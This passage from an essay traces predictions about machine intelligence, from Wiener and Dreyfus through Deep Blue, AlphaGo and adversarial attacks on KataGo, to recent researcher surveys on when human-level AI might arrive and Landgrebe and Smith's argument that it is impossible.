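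Samuel also had a psychological explanation for Wiener's fears. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost two decades later, he drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener. He wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that his fears had proved largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). But he admitted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's early expectations in handling information, and he expected them to enter many fields that Wiener had thought closed to them.

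In the early paper, Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from a will of their own. Samuel thought this was still true. But Wiener's 1960 example of the bottle factory illustrates the same point, so they disagreed more about how large the danger was than about where it came from.

Freethink's article, a reprint from Pessimists Archive, uses the episode to argue that such warnings are Luddite fears, and concludes that Wiener's prophecies, like Butler's, "didn't come true". That is fair to his prediction of mass unemployment but less fair to his article in Science, where his central claim was that machines already surpassed their designers in some respects. Samuel's checkers program had done so. Like Butler, Wiener set no date for the larger danger, so neither warning counts as a failed forecast.

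### Networks whose abilities nobody wrote

Samuel acknowledged to Burck one apparent exception to his rule. People might someday build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron could already learn to recognise letters by strengthening connections in a network of artificial nerve cells. Samuel guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

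Burck also estimated that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But his own figures give a total of about $10.5 billion for ten billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, roughly a hundred-millionth of his estimate.

Today's AI systems use networks with adjustable connections, though they are not copies of the brain. A training program shows the network examples, measures its errors and slightly adjusts the connections to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. Samuel had to supply his program with features of the checkerboard, but a modern network finds its own, and its developers often cannot say what those features are. A language model can write a passable sonnet although nobody gave it the detailed rules that Burck thought a computer would need.

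Samuel could still say that a modern network produces nothing that people have not put in, since they supply the training method and much of the text it learns from. That is a reasonable argument for giving people credit for the network's output. But his argument for lasting human superiority depended on people understanding how to do a task before a machine could do it, and the developers of a modern network often lack that understanding.

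Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They thought that Turing's imitation game rewarded programmers for tricking the judges. In their test, a machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, and not from a hardware fault.
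3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced the output from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

The second condition excludes the malfunctions that Samuel also set aside. Whether a modern network meets the third depends on how detailed an explanation must be. Developers can explain how they trained the network and what arithmetic it performs, but they often cannot explain why it wrote a particular sentence. If researchers later learned to explain this, the network would no longer pass, although its sentences would be as good as before. The test therefore measures whether a machine originates something, not how well it performs. A checkers program that never lost a game would fail if its designers could explain every move.

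## Chess and Go: from "machines cannot" to machines that always win

Samuel's checkers program beat its author but never the best human players. Chess and Go are much harder for a computer than checkers, and for decades well-informed people doubted that a program would ever beat the champions. A program beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

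### What Dreyfus wrote in 1965

Popular histories often portray Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, as the man who said computers could not play chess. According to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, he said no program could beat even a ten-year-old. A blog post from CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and computing, attributes a similar belief to him.

Dreyfus did not write that. In his 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He added that the world championship was only two years away, mocking Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would be champion by 1967. The ten-year-old was a real opponent, a novice who had beaten a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw in October 1960. Both remarks described existing programs.

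The report does contain a forecast, though. Dreyfus thought that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a part of the board that looks promising or dangerous, without going through the alternatives one by one, and then "counts out" particular moves and replies. Computers could count out, but the possibilities multiply too fast for them to count out every one. He argued that zeroing in depends on a vague awareness of the whole board that a digital computer cannot have.

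Programmers hoped to replace this awareness with rules of thumb, but Dreyfus thought such rules would be circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on who is attacking and whether there is a forced checkmate, and those depend on which pieces are in danger. A program would play badly if its definitions were crude, and would never finish working them out if they were complete.

Dreyfus granted that chess is finite, so a computer could in principle calculate all of it. But he thought significant progress in activities such as chess and Go would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. This prediction about digital computers proved wrong.

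In 1967 the MIT researcher Seymour Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, recounts that a newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves beside the sentence about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right about the sentence, although Papert could fairly ask whether he would have written it if he had known a strong program was about to appear. The game is poor evidence of MacHack's strength. A chess coach's 2017 post, *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, calls Dreyfus "simply a beginner".

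Papert's better objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, and never asked what a computer with a million times their capacity might do. Papert took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position, and 7 in checkers. At those rates, a program that looks six moves ahead, three by each side, must consider 729 million sequences (30⁶) in chess and about 118,000 in checkers. The chess search takes more than eight days at 1,000 positions a second and less than four seconds at 200 million.

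### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Some chess players made better predictions than Dreyfus by setting a date. David Levy, a Scottish master, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1989 a program called Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

Others thought a machine could become champion only if it had much more than skill at chess. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat the computer Deep Thought in 1989. He said then that a computer that could beat the champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history and people, which he considered impossible.

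IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, lost a match to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. In May 1997, in New York, it beat him 3½–2½. Like Samuel's checkers program, it looked ahead and used weighted features to score the positions it reached. It usually searched about 12 moves ahead, counting both sides, and went further along lines with checks and captures. Its score used thousands of features, such as king safety, and engineers and grandmasters had set most of the weights by hand. It then worked backwards from the scores, assuming it would choose the highest at its own turns and its opponent would choose the lowest.

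A full search to depth 12 would cover 30¹² sequences, which would take Deep Blue about 84 years at 200 million positions a second. But a program can ignore most of them without changing its choice. If one move guarantees a score of +1 and a second move allows a reply that leaves the program at −2, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because they cannot make that move any better. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to search only about 2 × 30⁶ sequences, which would take about seven seconds. No program orders its moves that well, but Deep Blue had minutes for each move.

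Kasparov found Deep Blue's play hard to interpret. According to Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, later revealed that a sacrifice Kasparov had taken for a sign of intelligence was a glitch. The program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard made it play one at random. After the second game, in which Deep Blue slowly built up an advantage and gave him no chances, Kasparov accused IBM of cheating. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that he kept up the charge for nearly 20 years. It was harder for outsiders to verify how the machine had found its moves than to verify the score.

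A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, and IBM retired it without a rematch. Later matches left no doubt that the best programs could outplay the best humans. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program that ran on an ordinary computer. Programs on today's phones are much stronger than any human player.

None of these programs could write a play, so Kasparov was wrong about what would follow from his defeat, and Hofstadter had overestimated what a program would need to beat Kasparov.

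### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

A Go player can choose from about 250 moves in a typical position, and nobody had managed to write a good scoring formula for the game. In 1997, after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, the program AlphaGo, made by Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.

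AlphaGo also searched ahead, but it had learned where to look. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict the next move in strong players' games, using about 30 million positions. It then improved a copy of the network by making it play against itself, and used the resulting games to train a second network to estimate who was winning. In the search, AlphaGo repeatedly followed a line of play into the future, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

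*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result of the move in the search so far, *P* is the probability that the first network gives it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. At the end of each line, AlphaGo combined the second network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, and updated the averages. Finally it played the move that it had tried most often. With invented numbers, *N* = 100 and *c* = 1, the rule works like this:

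| | Average result *Q* | Probability *P* | Tries *n* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.58 |
| Move B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.60 |

The first network rates A much higher than B, but B has done better in the search, so the search tries B next. AlphaGo could therefore find moves that people rarely play. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had, and describes an attempt to teach such knowledge to people.

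The second network also made mistakes. Lee won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability, and for some time afterwards the program's evaluation of its position was wrong.

AlphaGo's design has the two parts that Dreyfus described. The first network picks out a few promising moves, roughly as a human player zeroes in, and the search counts out the sequences that could follow. AlphaGo avoids Dreyfus's circle because nobody has to define "danger" for it. Dreyfus was right that good play at Go needs something besides counting out, but a digital computer was able to supply it.

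A later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. Within months it lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so if both numbers are on the same scale, the best human should win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

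### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual endeavour, but many people described Deep Blue's 1997 victory as mere calculation.

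In 1968, Papert had already made the complaint about moving the goalposts when he asked whether Dreyfus counted MacHack as a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because the program was not world champion or did not think like a person, then he was attacking a claim that AI researchers didn't need to make, since ordinary human competence would have been enough for them. If he said yes, he had been wrong about chess, and the same method might mislead him about translation or vision. Either way, Papert argued, Dreyfus could no longer say where the limit of digital computers lay.

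But people may also change their minds because they have learned something about the task. Among humans, skill at chess is some evidence of other mental abilities, because a person uses the same brain for all of them. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess well without those other abilities. So chess is a bad test of general intelligence in machines, and someone who stops using it as one is correcting an error.

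Dreyfus could also say that he had set his standard in advance. In a 1965 footnote, he wrote that a program which imitates investment bankers shows only that the activity is "sufficiently simple and stereotyped to be formalized". He thought the intelligence lay in discovering the rules. This argument applies much better to Deep Blue, whose makers wrote most of its rules, than to AlphaGo Zero, which discovered its own way of playing.

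It is reasonable to conclude from Deep Blue that chess does not require general intelligence, but unreasonable to deny that the machine was really good at chess. A critic who stops counting each task as a test of intelligence once a machine masters it cannot treat the remaining tasks as evidence of a permanent limit, since the same critic would once have included chess and Go among them.

The victories refute the claim that chess and Go are beyond machines, but they do not show that machines will master everything. Both games have fixed rules, a position both players can see in full and an undisputed result, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times. Many other tasks lack the objective test of success that Wiener thought such learning required.

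### When people and machines played together

Dreyfus also made a good forecast about chess. He wrote in 1965 that a player who could zero in on an interesting area and then have a machine count out the alternatives "would be a formidable opponent". Kasparov tried this in 1998 in a match where both players used computers. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to a better way of working with the machines. He wrote that Hydra, a computer built for chess like Deep Blue, had been no match for a strong human player with a fairly weak laptop.

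For some years, teams of skilled players and programs had an advantage over programs playing alone. That advantage disappeared as the programs improved, and by about 2017 programs alone were finishing ahead of the teams.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a program makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 moves, and its human partner corrects 20 of them but wrongly overrules 5 good moves. The partnership gains a net 15 good moves. If a later program makes only 2 mistakes, and the partner corrects one but still overrules 5 good moves, the partnership loses a net 4. The partner is as good at chess as before, but can now help most by not interfering. People can still contribute by preparing openings or choosing which programs to use. But in correspondence chess, which allows computer help, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, leaving little room for anyone to show an advantage.

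The same thing could happen in any job where someone checks a machine's work. The checker is useful only while the machine makes enough mistakes that the checker can recognise. The chess record does not show how long human checking will stay useful in other jobs.

### What happened to human players

Human chess did not decline after machines surpassed the best players. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million members in December 2022, and spectators still follow Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, although a chess program on a phone can beat him. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Lee's loss made Go better known, and players acquired much better teaching tools.

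Lee retired in 2019 and said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Chess is reassuring mainly about work that people value because a human does it. Chess professionals kept their occupation for that reason, whereas human computers lost theirs because an army that needed the path of a shell did not care who calculated it. Even in chess, tournament organisers now have to stop players from secretly consulting programs.

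Go players also improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, a superhuman program estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after the move it would have chosen. The study rated human decisions as better when the gap between the two estimates was smaller. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

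Human players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that were absent from earlier records, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Their measure has a weakness. It judged players with the same kind of program they were learning from, so someone who simply memorised a program's favourite openings would score well. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* does find that people have chosen the same moves as such a program much more often since 2017. But the programs are stronger than people in normal play, so copying their moves is usually an improvement.

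There is also better evidence that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained most. In a related study, players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

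These players learned from a machine and then competed without it. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study used one while they worked, and may have started searching less carefully. That difference may explain why the players improved and the doctors seemed to get worse, though no experiment has directly compared the two ways of using a machine.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any professional. He had no computer help during the games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which Pelrine co-wrote, describes a second program trained solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. That program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

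Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, so it doesn't beat KataGo by playing Go well. Its best method is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's, then surround the ring from outside. A group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to its ring and plays elsewhere until it is too late, though a competent human would see the threat.

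More search helped KataGo, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the adversary could still win when KataGo used up to ten million steps of search for each move. Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's games and also used it to beat several other superhuman programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

KataGo's developer tried to repair it by adding examples of such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring, still won 56 per cent of its games against the repaired program, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search a move. Attacks on the original program had succeeded more often, so the training had made attacks harder. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and repair, and a different type of neural network, but new adversaries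 defeated those programs too.

These results conflict with the Elo calculation, which gives the best human about one win in 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero. The calculation assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. But amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single scale of strength can rank all four. The programs' ratings come from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go. A laboratory that calls a machine superhuman, even at one game, also needs to test it against people looking for its mistakes.

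## Predictions of human-level machines since 1957 and the surveys of researchers

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion by 1967, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. Sceptics can cite many other forecasts that leading researchers got wrong. These failures are better evidence for the sceptics than the history of the Luddites, because the forecasts were about machine intelligence.

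### Forecasts that failed

Simon announced the chess forecast in a talk in November 1957, and he and Newell published it in 1958. They also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967.

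In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Twenty years later, machines still could not clean a hotel room or follow an ordinary conversation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but in 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

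For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI from a collection of 257 predictions about AI, and compared each date with the year the prediction was made. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts favoured that range as much as non-experts did, and the newer predictions looked much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

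The collection is itself biased, because people who think human-level AI is three centuries away, or who have no idea when it will arrive, seldom publish a date. A run of failed predictions is also consistent with human-level AI being either late or impossible. If it arrives in 2045, all forecasts of "within twenty years" made before 2025 will be wrong, just as they would be if it never arrived.

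The rule of succession gives an idea of what the record is worth by itself. After *n* years without success, it puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the 69 years since 1957, gives a chance of 20/90, or about 22 per cent, that a human-level machine will be built in the next 20 years. Seven decades without such a machine are therefore a reason to doubt that one will come soon, but not to be confident that none will. The rule also treats 1965 and 2026 alike, although the computers of 1965 had a tiny fraction of today's power.

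The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and, he believed, were doing so again. He disputed the predicted dates for human-level machines, but he thought that general intelligence in a machine was possible in principle and that people were probably underestimating what AI would do in the long term.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Other forecasters expected too little progress. Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a program to master Go, and one did so 19 years later. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. They expected the best system to solve 12.7 per cent of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3 per cent. They slightly overestimated progress on another benchmark,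 which tests whether programs can recognise images altered to fool them.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reported a similar error. The median expert on its panel had given a coding result a 14 per cent chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then exceeded it. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 14 per cent chance should happen about one time in seven. But the Institute took recent benchmark results as a sign that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

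Forecasts that were too cautious were mostly about a single game or test, while those that were too bold were about general intelligence. Both errors can come from one false belief, such as the belief that only a generally intelligent machine could master chess. Someone who believes this may see chess programs improve and expect general intelligence soon, or may see that general intelligence is far away and doubt that a program will ever be champion. The same forecaster can therefore underestimate next year's benchmark scores and expect too early a date for a machine that can do everything.

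### What AI researchers expect

A few famous predictions don't show what AI researchers in general believe. Müller and Bostrom (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* on a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by some time between 2040 and 2050. About 31 per cent of the people they contacted replied.

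AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run larger surveys since 2016. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to leave aside tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered this question gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2047.

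AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. It describes the survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The date for even odds had moved to 2042.

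The surveys also asked when machines could do every occupation, with very different results:

| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Years ahead | Even odds for all occupations | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

In these surveys, the date by which researchers expect machines to do all tasks has come nearer. If they had always expected human-level AI in twenty years, the date would have receded by a year every year. But the last two forecasts fall within the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala often found among failed predictions, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what makes them better.

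A machine that beats human workers at every task need not greatly exceed the best human minds. Grace and colleagues therefore also asked how soon after high-level machine intelligence AI would become vastly better than humans in all professions. The median respondent gave this a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Grace and colleagues described an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument for it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Expecting superintelligence is therefore ordinary among published AI researchers, though few treat it as certain or expect it to follow immediately.

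Like Good, many researchers expect high-level machine intelligence and think it will probably do more good than harm. In 2023, 68 per cent of those surveyed thought that good outcomes from it were more likely than bad ones. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 34 per cent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34 per cent if it developed more slowly.

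### How wording changes the date

The gap of about 70 years between the two dates in the 2023 survey is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should not be much later than the date for tasks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some of the gap. But the instructions for both questions included "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The 774 people who answered the question about occupations had also just considered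 truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first may have made full automation seem further off.

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of each question. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance that the machine would exist would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. In the 2023 survey, the answers of those who named years implied even odds of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, by about 2040, while the answers of those who gave chances implied even odds in 34 years, by about 2057.

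The single date in a headline also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and read off the year when the average reached 50 per cent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. If slightly more than half the respondents were certain the machine would arrive in 2030 and the rest were certain it never would, the averaged curve would pass 50 per cent in 2030, although no respondent would have given a probability near 50 per cent.

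These effects are large enough that one survey can support both sides of a dispute. In 2015, Atkinson guessed that fully autonomous AI was closer to a century away than a decade. The 2016 survey's estimate of 120 years for all occupations supports his view, but its estimate of 45 years for all tasks better supports his opponents.

### Whether present methods are enough

Researchers can expect human-level machines and still doubt that today's methods will produce them. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. Scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to 76 per cent of respondents. They may have understood "current approaches" differently, with some imagining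 only larger text predictors and others including systems that also learn by trial and error.

In October 2026 the website Cybernews found a similar division in a much smaller poll of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4 per cent thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but only 3.9 per cent thought that nobody could build it. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the share who thought a breakthrough necessary rose to 69.6 per cent for superintelligence. Another 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, which suggests that the respondents disagreed about the definition as well as the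 date. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Someone who believes that present methods will fail can still expect breakthroughs to produce superintelligence in 2060. That date is less certain, however, because nobody can measure the rate of progress of a method that hasn't been invented yet.

### The forecasting panel of 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited a panel to answer repeated surveys for three years, whereas AI Impacts wrote once to thousands of researchers. The panel includes AI experts, economists and specialists in AI policy, as well as "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each early survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), compared with roughly a quarter of an hour for the AI Impacts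 survey. But because the Institute selected the members, the panel's median answer does not represent AI researchers in general, however many members reply.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports the panel's forecasts for AGI, which the Institute defined as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median forecast for the date of that agreement, if it happened, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

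Experts give AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. By this estimate, AGI becomes more likely than not some years after 2050, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent. The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians from two questions.

The AI Impacts definition also covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it seems harder to meet. Yet the researchers in that survey expected machines to meet it by 2042, earlier than the panel expected its own version of AGI. The dates evidently depended more on who was asked and how the question was worded than on how difficult the goal was.

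The Institute's question is also partly about what other people will think. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the forecast is settled by whether most panelists say that it exists. Answers to this kind of question are easy to misread as probabilities. In 2025 the Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid progress" should answer 30, but this does not mean she gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance of happening. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the Institute revised its report after a reader explained an error involving this framing.

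### What agreement among researchers is worth

In 2024 nine out of ten invited researchers did not reply to the AI Impacts survey, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. If researchers who expected human-level AI by the 2040s were twice as likely to reply as the others, and made up half of the respondents, they would be only a third of the people invited.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that selection on this scale is unlikely. In the 2023 survey, the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, respondents were paid, and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the result about risk,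 but less direct evidence about the predicted dates.

Some known biases make the combined forecast too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. Interviews with insiders have the opposite problem. In 2026 Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of such companies. It had approached them through its own contacts, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

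Even a perfect sample would only show what researchers believe. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody in the field takes superhuman machines seriously. But Simon, Newell and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone in their day, and their forecasts still failed. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the main divisions among experts are not technical. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. In their view, the two camps differ on questions that knowing how to train a neural network does not answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress speeds up, stays steady or levels off.

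It is hard to tell from early measurements whether growth will level off. Transformationalists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil expect exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps growing at the same percentage rate *r*. His critic Theodore Modis expects an S-curve, on which growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling. On a standard S-curve, a quantity at a fraction *x* of its ceiling grows at the rate *r*(1 − *x*), so at 5 per cent of the ceiling it still grows 95 per cent as fast as on the exponential curve. Modis could also misjudge a ceiling. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 per cent.

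They also suspect that the surveys are partly circular. When Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that human-level machines were likely by mid-century, he relied on surveys instead of Kurzweil's curves. But about 68 per cent of the respondents to his survey with Müller came from conferences the two men had organised, where Kurzweil's ideas were probably familiar. This objection is weaker against the AI Impacts surveys, which found respondents through lists of published papers. Still, researchers read the same books and follow the same news, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their forecasts independently.

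## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that general machine intelligence is mathematically impossible

Very few people in the Cybernews poll thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was impossible to build. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, defend this minority view at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022). They argue that AGI, by which they mean a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. If they are right, superintelligence is impossible too, and every forecast of its date is wrong. Their argument does not rely on the failure of past fears or forecasts.

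### From complex systems to impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith restated the argument and replied to objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). A condensed version of the argument follows.

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
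3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so a sample of their past behaviour does not come from the distribution that their future behaviour will follow.
4. Therefore nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, either by writing equations or by training a neural network.
5. A machine with general intelligence would need such a model.
6. Therefore nobody can build one.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems. The system's parts change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. An energy source keeps the system from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start can become large ones later, and non-ergodic. Simon gives the weather and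 the stock market as examples.

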